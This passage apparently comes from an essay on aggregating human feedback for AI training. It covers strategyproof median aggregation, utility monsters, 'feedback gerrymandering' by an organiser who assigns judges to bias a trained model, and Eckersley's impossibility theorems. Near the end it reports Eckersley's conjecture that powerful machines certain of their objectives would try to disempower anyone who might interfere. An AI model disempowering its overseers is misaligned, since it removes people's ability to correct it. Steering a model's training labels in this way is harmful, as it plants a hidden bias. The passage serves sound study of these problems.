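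Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any method under which labellers can never gain by lying delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labellers. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. Roughly, such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options, and both can turn out badly for nearly everyone.

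Their compromise estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature, takes the median estimate for every feature, and allows for uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible case. If nine labellers give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, the median is 5, and the labeller who gave 9 can't move it by claiming 900. With enough data, a labeller gains very little by lying, and the trained model approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The guarantees assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, which are both strong assumptions for a language model.

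A median also ignores monsters that report their preferences truthfully. In the ten-person example, each ordinary person prefers the equal split to the sum-maximising division by 21.6 points, while the monster prefers the sum-maximising division by 405. The median preference is for the equal split, but the sum-maximising division gives the ten people an average of 21 points more. Pivato proves that majority voting finds the best total when, for every pair of options, the median and the mean favour the same one. That condition fails here because the monster's large preference shifts the mean but not the median.

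Manipulation is possible even when every labeller is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who decides which people judge which items. The organiser predicts each person's judgements from their past ones and uses those predictions to assign judges. Everyone still does the same amount of work and every item gets the same number of judges, so participation counts look normal.

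In one experiment, 48 people had rated how dangerous traffic videos looked. Assigning three judges to each training video to raise the ratings increased the trained model's scores by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and assigning them to lower the ratings reduced the scores by 3.5 points. In a test with judgements of chatbot safety, the share of answers that the model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points in one split of the data but by only 5 to 9 points in three others, and at least one of those smaller increases could be due to chance.

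Setting half of the video assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements reduced the gap between the two manipulated models from 7.0 points to 2.8. Liu and colleagues also tried fixing the number of items of each kind that a person judges, which helped with the videos but not with the chatbot answers. None of the repairs in the first table addresses this problem, because the bias enters before there are any utilities to combine.

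### Machines that are unsure of their objective

Most of these repairs give the machine a complete ranking of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have one. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that several attractive principles about populations contradict one another. One of them works roughly like this:

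1. Start with a million people who all have excellent lives, at 100 points each.
2. Raise them to 101 and add a huge crowd at 1 point each. Everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are worth living, so the world is no worse.
3. Put everyone at 2 points. If the crowd is large enough, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
4. Raise everyone to 3 points, which is clearly better.
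5. But some population with excellent lives is surely at least as good as any number of people at 3 points, and if the first million are such a population, we are back where we started.

The crowd in this argument is Parfit's other utility monster. Together, the principles imply that the first world is better than itself, so any objective that ranks all the worlds has to break at least one of them. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to choose which one to break while people disagree so deeply.

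He proposes that the machine treat some comparisons as unsettled, and he works out how much uncertainty this takes. If the machine may leave pairs unranked, it has to leave at least two steps of the cycle open, because otherwise the remaining steps would settle the missing one. If it assigns probabilities instead, the chances of error add up to at least 1, because every possible ranking gets at least one step wrong. In a cycle of four comparisons, like this one, at least one principle therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated, and for n comparisons the figure is 1/n.

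Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while uncertain machines will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either claim.

A machine that is uncertain which rule is right still has to act. Suppose a planner is unsure whether the sum or maximin is right in the ten-person example at slope 5, and ranks two divisions only when both rules agree. It can reject any division that gives the monster less than 6.4 units or more than 91. Between those limits, every extra unit for the monster raises the total and lowers the minimum, so the planner can't rank any two divisions in that range and rules out almost none of the divisions in dispute.

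Eckersley says such a machine could, among other things, do nothing, choose at random or ask a person, and he admits that none of its options is ideal. Choosing at random could still give the monster 90 units. A person would need some way to decide, and Eckersley warns that people often miss important principles. Weighing the two rules by their probabilities requires an exchange rate between the total and the minimum, and he objects to blending moral theories for that reason. Following the more probable rule avoids the exchange rate but ignores the stakes, so a machine that assigned the sum a probability of 51 per cent would give the monster 91 units.

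I think this reply succeeds against the claim that high-stakes machines should have no complete objective, at least when the population is fixed. Arrhenius's theorems concern comparisons between populations of different sizes, and both the sum and maximin rank every division among the same ten people without contradiction. The proposal is more convincing as a rule for when a machine should stop and consult someone. That rule also has a drawback, because all ten people have nothing until the machine gets an answer and distributes the 100 units.
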